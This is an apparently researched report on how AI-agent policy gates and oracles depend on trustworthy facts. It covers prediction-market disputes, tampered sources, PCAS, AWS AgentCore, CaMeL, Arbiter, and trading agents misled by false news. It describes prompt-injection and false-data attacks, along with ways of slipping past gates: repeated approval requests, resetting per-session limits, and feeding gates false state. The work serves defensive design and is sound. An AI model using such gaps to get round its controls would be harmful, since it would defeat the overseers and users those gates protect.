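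The rules of a market on whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by 31 May 2026 did not say whether the sale also had to be confirmed by then. On 1 June the company disclosed that it had sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May. Some traders argued that the date of the sale decided the question, but Polymarket told voters that confirmation also had to come within the market's timeframe. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* (2026) reports that "no" shares traded at 89 cents while the vote was pending. Nobody disputed the facts, and one more sentence in the original rules would have settled the matter. The Iran market dispute was over whether an interim agreement met a requirement for a "permanent" end to hostilities, a term that is harder to define in advance.

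When the evidence doesn't settle a question, voters look for some other sign of how the majority will vote. The penalty encourages this because it applies to minority votes, right or wrong. Secret voting is supposed to stop people from copying each other, but voters may announce their choices. In a $12 million market on whether Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March 2026, Devor found that the odds of "yes" rose as high as 96.5% after a holder with roughly 10% of the vote announced support for it. Polymarket then stated that there was no consensus of credible reporting that the two had spoken. Dozens of voters switched, and the market settled as "no".

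Under Polymarket's rules, such clarifications cannot change the basic intent of a question. But a clarification can decide a close case, so bettors are trusting Polymarket's judgement as well as UMA's voters. A lawsuit filed in 2026 alleges that the settlement process is open to manipulation (Vigna, 2026, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*).

Kalshi, a rival, decides outcomes itself and told Devor that it avoids disputes by wording its contracts carefully. A developer who writes a gate needs the same care. "Release payment when the supplier delivers" leaves open whether half a shipment or a pallet of broken goods counts. A better rule would specify the quantity, the person who must sign for the delivery and the relevant date.

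### When somebody alters the source

Some critics of UMA want to replace voting with deterministic settlement, in which software reads a named source and pays out automatically. This would remove the voters' conflicts of interest but give people more reason to tamper with the source.

Polymarket often relied on an interactive map by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank, for bets on the war in Ukraine. In November 2025 the map briefly showed a Russian advance in the town of Myrnohrad that does not appear to have happened. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reports that the edit coincided with the settlement of a bet on whether Russia would capture the town, and then disappeared. People had wagered $1.3 million on the market, according to investingLive (2025).

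The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a think tank, confirmed in its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) that somebody had made an unauthorised edit on the night of 15–16 November, and said it had removed the edit before the next day's work began. The statement did not mention betting. According to investingLive, ISW later took a researcher off its staff page, but none of this establishes who made the edit or why.

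ISW now displays a note while its staff are changing the map and another when the day's version is final. Anyone who relies on the map can protect themselves simply by ignoring it until the second note appears, but a two-hour challenge period can end long before then. If the rules make the map decisive, an honest voter might also feel bound to accept a false edit.

Physical instruments are vulnerable too. On 6 and 15 April 2026, a weather sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport in Paris recorded sudden evening spikes in temperature. Polymarket users had bet on the day's temperature, and betting on those two days was more than double the usual volume, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). Newswav puts the winnings at $34,000.

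France's weather agency, Météo-France, told DL News that it had filed a criminal complaint about suspected tampering, based on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" and an analysis of the sensor's data. Police opened an investigation. Accounts of how somebody might have tampered with the sensor are unverified, and no court has yet found that tampering occurred.

Comparing the reading with readings from nearby stations would probably have exposed a spike confined to one sensor. A market could also wait for the agency to review its data. Météo-France's complaint became public on 23 April, eight days after the second spike, so waiting a few hours might not have been enough.

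In both cases, a person could have influenced the payout without owning a single UMA token. The security condition therefore has to use the cheapest way to produce a false answer:

the smallest of (cost of corrupting the vote, cost of altering the source, cost of getting a false answer past challengers) > gain from the false answer

Raising the bond or the value of the token does not prevent tampering with a sensor that anyone can reach. A market that relies on such a sensor is safe only if the bets are small or other evidence can overrule the reading.

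### Which actions can wait

An optimistic oracle can also control actions directly. OpenZeppelin (2023) audited UMA's Optimistic Governor, which manages the funds of organisations run by token holders. Each organisation publishes its rules in ordinary language, and anyone may propose a payment. The payment can go ahead only if nobody disputes it during a waiting period, because a dispute deletes the proposal.

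A company could put a similar gate in front of an AI agent without tokens or bonds. Before the agent pays a supplier $200,000 for a delivery, the gate could notify the warehouse and wait four hours for an objection. A manager would settle any dispute. The warehouse staff can see whether the goods arrived, which makes them better judges than anonymous voters.

The delay is worthwhile when:

chance that the fact is false × loss prevented > cost of checking + cost of waiting

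If 1% of delivery reports are false and the warehouse would catch them all, checking a $200,000 payment saves $2,000 on average. Checking a $40 refund saves 40 cents, which is less than the cost of the five minutes an employee would spend on it. A shop with 500 refunds a day would need about 42 hours of checking daily. An agent that takes ten gated steps in a row, each with a two-hour wait, would need at least 20 hours to finish.

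Cutting the checks but keeping the challenge period would be risky, because an optimistic gate approves any request that nobody challenges in time. If the warehouse is closed or the notification never arrives, the gate fails open and the payment goes through. For large payments, the gate should start the challenge period only after a named person has opened the request, or require that person's explicit approval. For small refunds, the shop could rely on a daily limit that the gate enforces immediately, and use the challenge period only for requests to raise the limit.

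## Policy engines for AI agents: where their facts come from

A policy engine is software that evaluates rules, or gates, each time an AI agent tries to use a tool. A gate might wait for a warehouse to object, or stop refunds at a daily limit. Designers of these engines have mostly worked on stopping a confused or manipulated model from getting around the rules. How well the rules work also depends on who can write each fact they use, which may be the agent, its user, the company or an outsider.

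### PCAS: rules over a graph of events

PCAS (Policy Compiler for Agentic Systems) takes an existing agent program and a set of rules, and adds a check before every action. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues designed it for rules that depend on earlier events, such as "no access to medical records without a supervisor's approval" (*Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*, 2026).

PCAS records every message, tool call and tool result as an event in a graph, with an arrow from each event to the events it influenced. When an agent proposes an action, PCAS follows the arrows backwards to collect every event that could have led to it. The part of the graph it collects is the reported state *r* in *g*(*a*, *r*).

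When several agents work at once, a list of events in time order would be less useful than the graph. If a supervisor approves one agent's request just before another agent acts, the list would show an approval followed by an action, with nothing to indicate that the two are unrelated, whereas the graph would have no arrow between them.

Developers write the rules in a version of Datalog, a logic language whose programs always finish. Two lines are enough to trace influence through any number of steps:

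*z* depends on *x* if an arrow leads from *x* to *z*

*z* depends on *x* if *z* depends on *y* and an arrow leads from *x* to *y*

A rule can then block an email to an outsider if the email depends on both an untrusted file and a secret one. PCAS permits an action only if at least one rule allows it and none denies it.

A component called the reference monitor makes this check before the action runs. It confirms the agent's identity and asks the policy engine for a decision. An allowed action runs and becomes a new event in the graph. If the action is denied, the agent receives an explanation, often with a suggested remedy, and can try something else.

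The researchers first tested PCAS on six customer-service tasks, each designed to provoke a particular violation. Each of three models attempted every task five times. The models completed 43 of 90 runs correctly with the policy only in the prompt, and 84 of 90 with PCAS. The paper describes this as compliance rising from 48% to 93%, but those percentages are the shares of runs that succeeded. None of the six failures under PCAS came from a policy violation.

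The researchers later renamed the system FORGE and ran it on all 164 airline and shop tasks in the same benchmark, this time leaving the written policy in every agent's prompt. The gains were much smaller. Based on their published breakdown, success rose from about 75% to 81% on the airline tasks and from 86% to 87% on the shop tasks. These figures are a better guide to ordinary work, because the six tasks in the earlier test were chosen to cause problems.

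Another test used a drug-safety system in which agents needed approval before querying a US government database. Without PCAS, the agents made 42 unapproved queries in 15 runs, and with it they made none. But agents got approval from a registration tool that refused the first request and granted a later one, and PCAS advised them to keep asking. The researchers designed the test this way to study persistence. In a real system, an approval that an agent can get by asking again would give little protection.

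### An accurate log of a false answer

PCAS treats the agents as untrusted and assumes that its own components, the network, the operating system and the hardware are sound. It also assumes that every action and information flow passes through its software. An agent that can run arbitrary code might break this assumption by passing information through a shared file, which would leave no arrow in the graph.

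Only PCAS's own software can add events to its log, so an agent cannot invent a tool result. But a gate's decision may also depend on the answers to two further questions.

| Question | Example | What can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the tool return this? | The courier's system answered "lost" at 10:04 | A log that the agent cannot edit |
| Is it true? | The parcel really is lost | Evidence from somebody who has looked for it |
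| Did the agent cause it? | The agent had filed the report that changed the status | A record of what the agent is able to change |

A tamper-proof log makes *r* an exact copy of what the tools returned, including anything false. Similarly, the valid signatures at Ostium proved who had signed a price but not that the price was right. In one FORGE demonstration, a coding agent cannot publish its work until a security scanner has passed every edit. The log proves that the scanner reported a pass, but as Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge, the agent can still publish code with a flaw that the scanner missed.

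An agent's permitted actions can also change the facts a rule relies on, so that a fact is true but defeats the rule's purpose. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete the largest file in a folder. FORGE identifies the largest file from the folder listing and lets the agent delete only that one. After that deletion, a new listing correctly shows a different file as the largest, so a gate that relied on the new listing would approve another deletion. FORGE prevents this by refusing a deletion if any listing in the agent's history shows a different file as the largest.

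### Amazon's temporal policies

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a policy engine as part of Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the full release on 3 March. According to AWS, a gateway between the agent and its tools blocks every call that no rule permits. The original rules depended only on the current request. AWS has since added temporal policies, which also depend on earlier events.

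According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the engine records each action with its inputs, its outputs and the identity behind it. A rule can check for a matching event within a window of up to 24 hours, count events or add up a field's values. In one example, an agent may sell shares only if an approval tool has returned "approved" within the past hour for the same stock and the same number of shares. This is a sensible source of facts because the rule uses the approval tool's output, not the agent's account of it. The rule would need another condition to stop the agent from using one approval twice.

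Each rule covers only the events of a single session, and the calling application chooses the session's ID. AWS warns that a new session starts a new count, so a limit of $60,000 per session allows $600,000 over ten sessions. The company's login software should assign the ID so that the agent cannot choose it, and any limit that has to hold across sessions belongs in a database the sessions share.

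HKU SPACE's copy of *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a post by three AWS employees, gives seven sample rules for an imaginary private bank, several of which depend on facts that the agent can write.

| Purpose of the rule | Fact that the sample code reads | Who can write it |
|---|---|---|
| Large trades need approval | The cost stated in the proposed trade | The agent |
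| No selling at a loss after buying | The profit stated in the proposed sale | The agent |
| Trades need a fresh price | A price lookup that finished within 30 seconds | The agent, by making a lookup |
| One approval covers one trade | An approval call marked "approved" | Anyone allowed to make that call |

The stated cost is safe to use if the trading tool enforces it as a spending limit. If the tool instead buys a given number of shares and only records the cost, an arithmetic error by the model can cause a trade to skip approval. In that case, the tool should calculate the cost itself, using a price that the agent did not supply. The price rule checks only that the agent recently asked for a price, not how old the price was or whether it was for the right stock.

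Some of the sample code also doesn't match its description. The rule that should tie each trade to a portfolio from the client's profile does not reference the portfolio. The rule that should withdraw trading rights after 15 minutes without an adviser is reversed, so it permits trades only when no adviser has been active. The post has several trading conditions as separate permissions, but according to AWS's documentation, one applicable permission is enough to allow a trade. Conditions that must all hold need to be in one rule or written as prohibitions.

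A developer could find such faults by running the rules in the engine's log-only mode, which records decisions without enforcing them. Mathematical analysis is less help here because, according to InfoQ (2026), the automated reasoning tools for AWS's older rule language do not support temporal conditions.

### Tracking where each value came from

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), records the origin of every value an agent uses. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. Another model, which has no access to tools, extracts details from documents and web pages. As the program runs, CaMeL labels each value with its source and the people allowed to see it, then checks those labels before allowing each tool call.

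Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a report, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. Text planted in the notes cannot add a step to the plan, because the planning model never reads them. The planted text could still cause the other model to return a stranger's address. The label shows that the address came from the notes, so a gate can require the user's confirmation before the report goes out. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and banking tasks with planted instructions, CaMeL solved 77% of tasks with its security guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an agent without defences.

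The level of detail in the labels greatly affects how much work an agent can still do. Palumbo and colleagues ran two kinds of policy on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an old model. One, modelled on an earlier system called FIDES, blocks important actions once the agent has read anything untrusted. The other checks the origin of each argument, so it allows an email to an address the user supplied even if the agent has also read a suspicious web page. In every case, the agent received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results.

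| Defence | Attacks scored as successful | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder only | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| Reminder, and a block after untrusted reading | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| Reminder, and a check on each argument's origin | 0.9% | 62.5% |

Most of the attacks that still counted as successful under the two policies were attempts the gate had blocked. In the rest, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its final answer without using a tool, so the gate had nothing to check.

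Labels of this kind do not make a source reliable. A delivery status carries the label "courier" even when it is wrong. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) partly addresses this by giving each observed fact a probability and carrying the uncertainty through the rules. If a refund depends on three facts, each 99% likely to be true, the chance that all are true is at least 97%, however their errors are related. Somebody still has to estimate the 99%, and a source's usual error rate is no guide once a person has a reason to falsify its data.

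### Arbiter: fixed checks combined with a model's judgement

Some of the facts a gate needs, including what the user wanted, exist only in ordinary language. *Auditable LLM Arbiter for DeFi Security* (Yao, Jagannath and colleagues, February 2026) presents Arbiter, which compares a user's request with the blockchain transaction that other software has prepared. If the user asked to receive at least 0.50 units of a token and the transaction accepts 0.48, the network would still process it and the user would lose out.

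Arbiter checks addresses, number formats and sanctions lists with fixed code, and uses GPT-4o to judge whether the transaction suits the request. The checks form a graph, so later ones can use earlier results. If a check marked as critical fails, Arbiter rejects the transaction immediately.

The researchers built 18,000 test cases from real transactions and put a deliberate fault into three quarters of them. The table gives the share of correct decisions for each of the three DeFi services.

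| Service | Arbiter | Fixed checks alone | Best method using only a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compound | 97.4% | 44.1% | 69.7% |
| CoW Protocol | 96.2% | 83.2% | 61.7% |
| Uniswap | 99.9% | 66.1% | 72.5% |

The comparison methods were weak. If each service had the same mix of cases, a program that rejected everything would have scored 75%, better than any method that used only a model. Still, fixed checks and model-based checks clearly complement each other. On Compound, fixed checks caught only 36% of the transactions that departed from the user's wishes, and a single prompt to GPT-4o caught 52% of the technical faults. Arbiter caught more than 93% of both. It also rejected about 9% of the sound transactions on CoW.

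All the faults were in the requests or the transactions. The prices and fees came from historical records, and the researchers did not test false data feeds. A model might flag bitcoin at $5,000 as absurd, which a rule without a price limit would miss, but a courier's false entry for an ordinary parcel would offer no such clue. Arbiter also takes five to seven seconds to decide, and the facts can change in that time.

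### The gap between checking and acting

Suppose an account holds $100, and a gate approves a payment only if the balance covers it. An agent requests two payments of $80 at almost the same moment.

| Step | Event | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The gate reads $100 and approves payment A | $100 |
| 2 | The gate reads $100 and approves payment B | $100 |
| 3 | The payment tool sends A | $20 |
| 4 | The payment tool sends B | −$60 |

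The gate read the correct balance both times, so *r* matched *s* at each check. The balance then changed before the tool sent payment B. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error.

DeFi lenders largely avoid this problem for facts stored on their own ledger. The smart contract checks the collateral and pays out the loan in one transaction, and no other transaction can change the ledger partway through. A policy engine for AI agents usually runs separately from the tools it controls, which leaves a gap between the decision and the action. The gap can last for minutes in a system like PCAS, where a rule may rely on an order lookup from early in the conversation.

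With ordinary traffic, the risk from a short gap is small. If an account's balance changes once every ten minutes on average, it will change during a six-second gap about 1% of the time. Agents raise the risk by making several calls at once. In Palumbo and colleagues' airline tests, agents made more than one call in about a third of the turns in which they used tools, even though the airline's policy allowed only one at a time.

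Rules that check an agent's action history have the same weakness. InfoQ notes that a policy can work when calls are made in sequence but fail when they overlap. In AgentCore, an action's result is added to the history only after the action finishes, so a rule that looks for earlier results will miss those of actions still running. AWS advises developers to wait for each response before sending a request that depends on it. That is good practice, but it relies on the calling program to order its calls correctly, and a policy engine is meant to catch the cases where the program fails to do so.

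The simplest remedy is for the payment tool to check the balance again just before it sends the money, which may shrink the gap from seconds to milliseconds. Two payments can still both pass the second check if they reach it at the same time.

Making the check and the action a single operation closes the gap. The tool tells the database to subtract $80 if the balance is at least $80, instead of reading the balance and then paying. The database completes one such instruction before it starts another on the same account, so payment B fails because only $20 is left. If the payment itself takes hours, the tool can use the same instruction to set the money aside, and put it back if the payment falls through.

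For approvals of a whole record rather than a single number, the tool can compare fingerprints of the record, as in Sankar and colleagues' gate, and refuse to act if the record has changed. Similarly, in FORGE's coding gate, a scan covers only earlier edits, so the agent has to rerun the scanner if it changes the code afterwards.

A company can use these stronger methods only on records it controls. A shop can lock its own table of refunds while it pays one out, but it cannot lock the courier's database. It has to check outside facts as late as possible before acting and limit the damage a wrong answer can do.

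### A refund agent from request to payment

Suppose a shop's agent handles missing parcels. It can look up orders, file loss reports with the courier, update customers' contact details and request refunds. A customer writes that order 1182, which cost $40, never arrived. As in the earlier refund example, the gate checks the customer, the price paid, any previous refunds and the courier's record. It also requires the money to go back to the original card and the shop's refunds for the day, including this one, to total no more than $2,000.

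| Fact | Who can write it | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Who is asking | The login system, and the agent if it can change the email address used to log in | Take the identity from the login system, and pause refunds for a day after a change of address |
| Price paid and original card | The payment service | Read both from the payment record, never from the agent's message |
| Earlier refunds on the order | The payment service | Check and update in one operation |
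| Parcel status | The courier's staff, and the agent through its loss reports | Accept only a status that the courier's staff have confirmed |
| The day's total | The payment service | Keep one counter for all agents and sessions, and update it in the same operation |

On Monday the agent files a loss report as part of its job, and the courier's system changes the parcel's status to "reported lost". If the gate accepted this status, it would be relying on the agent's own statement, repeated by another company's database. A complete log would not help, because the courier's system really did return that status. The gate therefore requires "confirmed lost", which the courier's staff enter after searching the depot.

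They do so on Thursday, and the agent requests the refund. The gate takes the customer's identity from the login system and gets the status from the courier again, instead of using the answer from earlier in the conversation. It then passes the request to the payment service. Before sending the money, the service checks the refund against the order and the daily limit and records the $40 as spent, all in one database operation. If the agent submits the request twice, the second attempt fails because the order has no money left to refund. If the card company rejects the payment, the service reverses the entry.

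The courier's staff could still be mistaken or dishonest. Investigating every $40 refund would cost more than it saved, so the shop relies on the daily limit and looks for errors afterwards. If its contract makes the courier pay for lost parcels, the shop can claim for each one. If the courier then rejects a claim because it has proof of delivery, the shop learns that the courier's record of the loss was false. If the shop files claims weekly, the daily limit keeps its losses between checks to at most $14,000.

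A more expensive order, such as a $900 camera, can justify a check before payment. The shop could add a rule that holds refunds above $500 until an employee calls the depot. The employee, not the agent, should record the result.

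## AI trading agents: order limits without input checks

Several stockbrokers now let customers connect an AI agent that places orders in their accounts. Trading agents rarely wait for a person to check the information behind an order, because their owners want them to act on news before prices adjust. Some of these orders are for options, and a seller of options can lose far more than the sale brings in. Wang and Saxena (2026) examined the safeguards on options agents in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*. They found that fewer than half of the agents that can trade have order limits outside the model, and none has an outside check on whether the information behind an order is true.

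### How the survey scored 26 agents

The researchers ran six searches on GitHub, a site where developers publish code, and found 765 different repositories (project folders). A keyword filter reduced these to 468. The researchers read these and kept the 215 in which a language model makes, proposes or can block options trades. Developers created 198 of the 215 in 2026, 129 of them within two weeks around a single programming contest.

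The researchers then scored 26 systems: all eight agent interfaces they found at brokers, both academic systems, all seven public projects with at least 20 GitHub stars (a rough measure of popularity), and nine less popular projects chosen for variety.

They scored each system on 18 safeguards. Seven protect against honest mistakes and market movements, and eleven against manipulation. A system got full credit for a safeguard enforced outside the model. It got partial credit if the safeguard was optional, could be cleared by the agent, or depended on the model following an instruction. For each score, they cited a quotation and its location in the public code or documentation.

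| Finding | Systems |
|---|---|
| Can place orders | 22 of 26 |
| Can act with no mandatory human step | 17 of 26 |
| Can reach unbounded loss | 13 of 26 |
| Enforce a limit outside the model | 10 of the 22 that can place orders |
| Calculate and enforce a maximum loss before a trade | 4 of the 22 that can place orders |
| Authenticate their text sources | None of 26 |
| Cross-check market data against an independent feed | None of 26 |

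The last two rows count only systems that received full credit. Eight systems rely on a prompt instruction for the model to check its sources, but false text enters the same prompt.

The figure of ten is generous because it includes systems whose only limit is that a person must approve each order, and because six of the ten come from the group chosen for variety. Of the 15 systems not in that group that can place orders, only four have a limit outside the model. The two systems with the most safeguards, eight each, have three stars between them. No broker's interface enforces more than three safeguards.

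The scores are based on documented designs, and the researchers did not attack any of the systems. A broker may have unpublished safeguards, and a user may have switched off a documented one. One person scored the first 13 systems, a language model helped score the rest, and nobody independently repeated the scoring.

### Why a limit on size can miss the risk

A put option gives its buyer the right to sell 100 shares at a fixed price, called the strike, until a set date. The seller of the put receives a payment and must buy the shares at the strike if the buyer chooses to sell. A trader who sells one put can limit the risk by buying another with a lower strike.

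In Wang and Saxena's example, an agent sells a put with a strike of $100 and buys one with a strike of $95. It receives a net $1 per share, or $100 in total. If the stock falls below $95, the put it bought gains as much as the put it sold loses, so the loss stops growing. The table shows what happens if the second put is missing.

| Stock price when the options expire | Result with both puts | Result with the sold put alone |
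|---|---|---|
| $100 or more | +$100 | +$100 |
| $95 | −$400 | −$400 |
| $50 | −$400 | −$4,900 |
| $0 | −$400 | −$9,900 |

The worst case is almost 25 times larger without the protective put. (The example keeps the payment at $1 in both cases. An agent that did not buy the second put would receive slightly more, so it would lose slightly less.)

Both orders are bets that the stock will not fall much, so a check on trade direction does not distinguish them. A cap on the number of contracts could block the safe order, which has two contracts, while allowing the dangerous order, which has one.

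Selling a call, which gives the buyer the right to buy shares, is riskier still for someone who does not own the shares. The potential loss is unlimited because a stock price can rise indefinitely. Human traders have made this mistake too. In 2018, after the price of natural gas jumped 18%, a fund that had sold uncovered natural-gas options told about 290 clients that their money was gone and that they might owe more.

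Human approval does not solve the problem by itself, because an order with a missing half looks to the approver like a routine trade that brings in money. Wang and Saxena write that four of the 13 systems that can reach unbounded loss enforce a size cap, but their appendix gives little support for this. Three of the four require human approval, and for the fourth the appendix lists only a confirmation token.

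### A token that the agent requests and redeems

That token belongs to one broker's interface, which requires two steps for every order. The agent first submits the order as a trial run and receives a token. It then has 60 seconds to return the token and place the real order.

The check confirms that the final order is consistent with the one the agent tried out, and that the trial was recent. It can catch slips such as a change in quantity between the two steps. But no second party is involved, and an agent acting on a false report will request and redeem the token just as one with accurate information would.

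Wang and Saxena recommend sending the confirmation through a channel that the agent does not control. The confirmation should apply only to the exact order and show the broker's calculation of the maximum loss. A customer who expected to risk $400 would have a good chance of noticing a maximum loss of $9,900 on the screen.

### Misleading the model or misleading the gate

False data can lead the model to propose a bad action. It can also corrupt *r*, the reported state the gate reads, and so cause the gate to make a wrong decision.

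Suppose a gate allows an agent to put at most 20% of its account balance into one stock, and the account holds $10,000. A false news story leads the model to propose an $8,000 purchase. The gate reads the true balance, calculates a limit of $2,000, and blocks the purchase. But if the balance feed wrongly reports $50,000, the limit becomes $10,000 and the gate approves the purchase.

One contest project in the survey almost eliminates the harm a misled model can do. Its fixed checks run first, and the model can only decline trades that they have approved. A false story can therefore make the agent miss a good trade, but not place one that the checks rejected. The design still depends on the market data that the checks read, and its documentation does not describe comparing that data with a second source.

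### False news and a single agent

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, tested only whether false data misleads the model. They built a simple trading agent on GPT-4o-mini, an old and inexpensive model, and gave it market data for 15 US stocks. They then added a made-up news item and counted a success whenever the agent changed its action or trade quantity.

False news succeeded in 62% of the main runs, while text that tried to override the agent's instructions succeeded in 14%. When the researchers repeated the decisions 150 times without false text, none changed. The difference between the two success rates makes sense because an agent told to trade on news is following its instructions when it acts on a false report. Training a model to ignore planted instructions doesn't help against false news. A filter that examines only the text doesn't help either, since a false report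 can have the same wording as a true one.

Stronger models helped only partly. The success rate of the five strongest attacks was 65% with GPT-4o-mini, 44% with GPT-4o and 45% with GPT-5. None of these models is current.

The arrangement of the agents mattered more. In a separate test, false news changed a single agent's action in 75% of runs. When three analyst agents debated and a trader agent acted on their discussion, the rate was 74%. When the analysts instead reported to another agent that combined their views for the trader, the rate fell to 9%. The false story still appeared in at least one agent's output in every run. The improvement came at the last step, where the trader received a cautious summary and declined to act on it.

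The researchers also replayed two months of real prices for six stocks, giving each account $10,000 of its own money and $10,000 of borrowing. Each piece of false good news led the agent to buy about $16,000 of stock. A repeated campaign of good news left the accounts $1,309 better off on average than without it, mostly because one stock rose sharply. A campaign of bad news left them $309 worse off. An account's profit is therefore a poor guide to whether someone has manipulated its agent.

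The study is limited because it used one basic agent for most tests and its replay assumed that the agent's trades do not move prices. It also proposes, but does not test, a gate that would restrict how far one unverified news item can change a position. The gate would use a trust score based partly on agreement between sources, so someone who could fake that agreement would mislead both the gate and the model.

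### TradeTrap: false records of what an agent owns

In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) falsified other information as well as news. They replayed one month of prices for about 100 large US stocks and gave each agent $5,000. One kind of agent chose its own tools and steps, and the other followed a fixed sequence of analysis, decision and order. The researchers altered one part of the system at a time. The table shows the return over the month.

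| What the researchers altered | Agent that chooses its steps | Agent with fixed steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.8% | 0.9–1.0% |
| News | 5.3% (11.6% with true news) | 5.8% (no run with true news for comparison) |
| The agent's instructions | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Stored trading history | 1.9% | −0.2% |
| Reported current holdings | 9.8% | −61.0% |

The last row comes closest to testing a gate that receives false data. The researchers made the fixed-step agent's software always report that the agent held some of a stock. The agent kept selling to rebalance its portfolio, and because the simulation allowed short selling (selling borrowed shares), it built up a huge bet against a rising market. The fixed steps did not prevent this, because they relied on the false holdings.

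The software always showed the other agent's holding of a stock as zero, so the agent kept buying. Its return rose from 7.8% to 9.8% because the market was rising, but its largest holding also grew, from 39% of the portfolio to 63%.

A gate that refused any sale of more shares than the agent owned could have prevented the 61% loss, depending on where it got its data on holdings. Yan and colleagues kept a separate, accurate record of trades, and a gate that read this record would have stopped the sales as soon as the real shares ran out. If it had read the same false holdings as the agent, it would have kept approving them. The researchers did not test a separate gate of either kind. Their results cover only one month and leave out trading fees and the effect of large orders on prices.

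### Many agents selling at once

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) rates 15 academic designs for trading agents. None of the 15 papers describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the model, or a system that both traces where news came from and confirms it with a second source. Seven of the designs have published code, but none of it enforces a position limit or a stop-loss (a rule that sells after a set loss) outside the model. The code also can't place real orders, so anyone who connects one of the designs to a broker has to add the limits.

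To measure the effect of the missing controls, the researchers asked three newer models to manage a holding of 300 shares. After one false headline, the models sold in 77%, 100% and 100% of cases, nearly always the entire holding. The researchers also replayed old hoaxes. Gemini 3.5 Flash sold on a famous false tweet from 2013 in 28% of decisions, but in 96% after the researchers changed one name in the tweet. The model had apparently recognised the original hoax, which would not help it with a new one.

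The researchers then simulated an hour of trading in one stock, with up to 800 agents that each made a trading decision every four minutes. With 300 or more agents, the false headline made the stock fall by at least 5% in every run. The number of agents in a real market could be much larger, since Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 agent-run accounts by September 2026.

The next table gives the average deepest fall in price with 400 agents that behave like DeepSeek V4 Flash. The order freeze stops new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall. The loss limit caps each agent's holding and stops the agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position.

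| Control | After a false headline | In a crash that starts elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Order freeze | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| Loss limit | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Second source required for news | 0.1% | 17.3% |
| All three | 0.1% | 9.2% |

Requiring a second source prevents the crash that false news causes, but doesn't help when agents sell because the price is really falling. The order freeze and the loss limit work in both cases because they use prices and holdings, not the text the model reads.

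The effect of a loss limit depends heavily on whether it blocks further trades or forces sales. When the researchers replaced the loss limit with a stop-loss at the same 3%, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 tests, because each wave of automatic sales pushed more agents past their own thresholds. A limit that only refuses further trades cannot set off this chain of sales.

A simulated version of the trading pause that US exchanges use also failed. The pause starts when a price moves more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes. It never started in 300 runs with the false headline, because the agents sold over four minutes and the average fell along with the price. YieldBlox's 10% check had a similar flaw.

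The agents' shared four-minute schedule makes crashes more likely. When each agent had its own interval, between one and ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of runs, but 600 still caused one in 97%.

The simulation also gives the order freeze and the loss limit true prices from an honest broker. If the price feed had stayed at $100 while the market fell, neither control would have triggered. None of these four papers feeds false data to a separate gate and measures what it approves. In the options survey, Wang and Saxena predict that a false maximum-loss figure could disable the check that depends on it, but they did not test this. The losses at DeFi lenders and bridges are much stronger evidence of what happens when a gate has bad data.

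### Limiting the worst case

Wang and Saxena's main remedy for options agents does not require anyone to detect false information. Before an order goes to market, the broker calculates the most it could lose. It refuses the order if the loss is unbounded or exceeds the account's cap. For options that all expire on the same day:

maximum loss = −(lowest total profit at any stock price from zero upwards)

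Total profit changes at a steady rate between strikes, so a program only needs to calculate it at a price of zero and at each strike, then check whether it falls as the price rises above the highest strike. If it does, the loss has no limit. In the earlier example, the largest possible loss is $400 with both puts and $9,900 with one, so a $500 cap on losses would allow the first order and block the second.

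The calculation covers every possible stock price, so it does not need the current one. It gives the same result whether the news the model read was true or false. In this respect, the limit is like a dollar cap on loans against a thinly traded token.

Only four of the 22 systems that can place orders enforce such a maximum, and none of the four is among the 13 that can reach unbounded loss. Wang and Saxena also want brokers to approve an agent separately from its owner. Brokers assess a customer's experience and finances before allowing uncovered options, but this assessment does not cover the customer's software. Refusing uncovered options to all agents would remove the risk of unbounded loss at six of the eight broker interfaces without changing the agents.

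### What the limit still has to read

A limit on the worst case needs far less outside data than a rule based on market prices, but it does need some.

| Fact | Best source | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Options bought and sold, with strikes and dates | The order itself | The protective option may expire before the risky one |
| Price paid or received | A price limit written into the order | Without a price limit, the trade may cost more than expected |
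| Shares, options and cash already in the account | The broker's records | The gate may treat an uncovered option as covered |
| Losses already possible from other orders | One running total for the whole account | Many small orders may together exceed the cap |
| Which parts of the order have gone through | The exchange's reports | Half of a safe order may be a dangerous position |

The last row is a problem even when every record is accurate. If the exchange completes the sale of one put before the purchase of the other, the account is briefly exposed to the $9,900 loss. Some brokers avoid this by accepting both halves as a single order. Others handle them separately, which leaves a gap that Wang and Saxena list as an open problem. The gate also has to check later orders, because an agent can create the same exposure by selling only the protective put.

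The broker should calculate the maximum loss from the order's fields. If it instead accepts a figure from the agent or one of its tools, it loses the method's main advantage.

### Useful trades that the limit forbids

A low cap on worst-case loss blocks many sensible trades. Suppose the cap is $500 and a stock costs $100.

| Trade | Worst-case loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Sell one put and buy another, as in the example | $400 | Approve |
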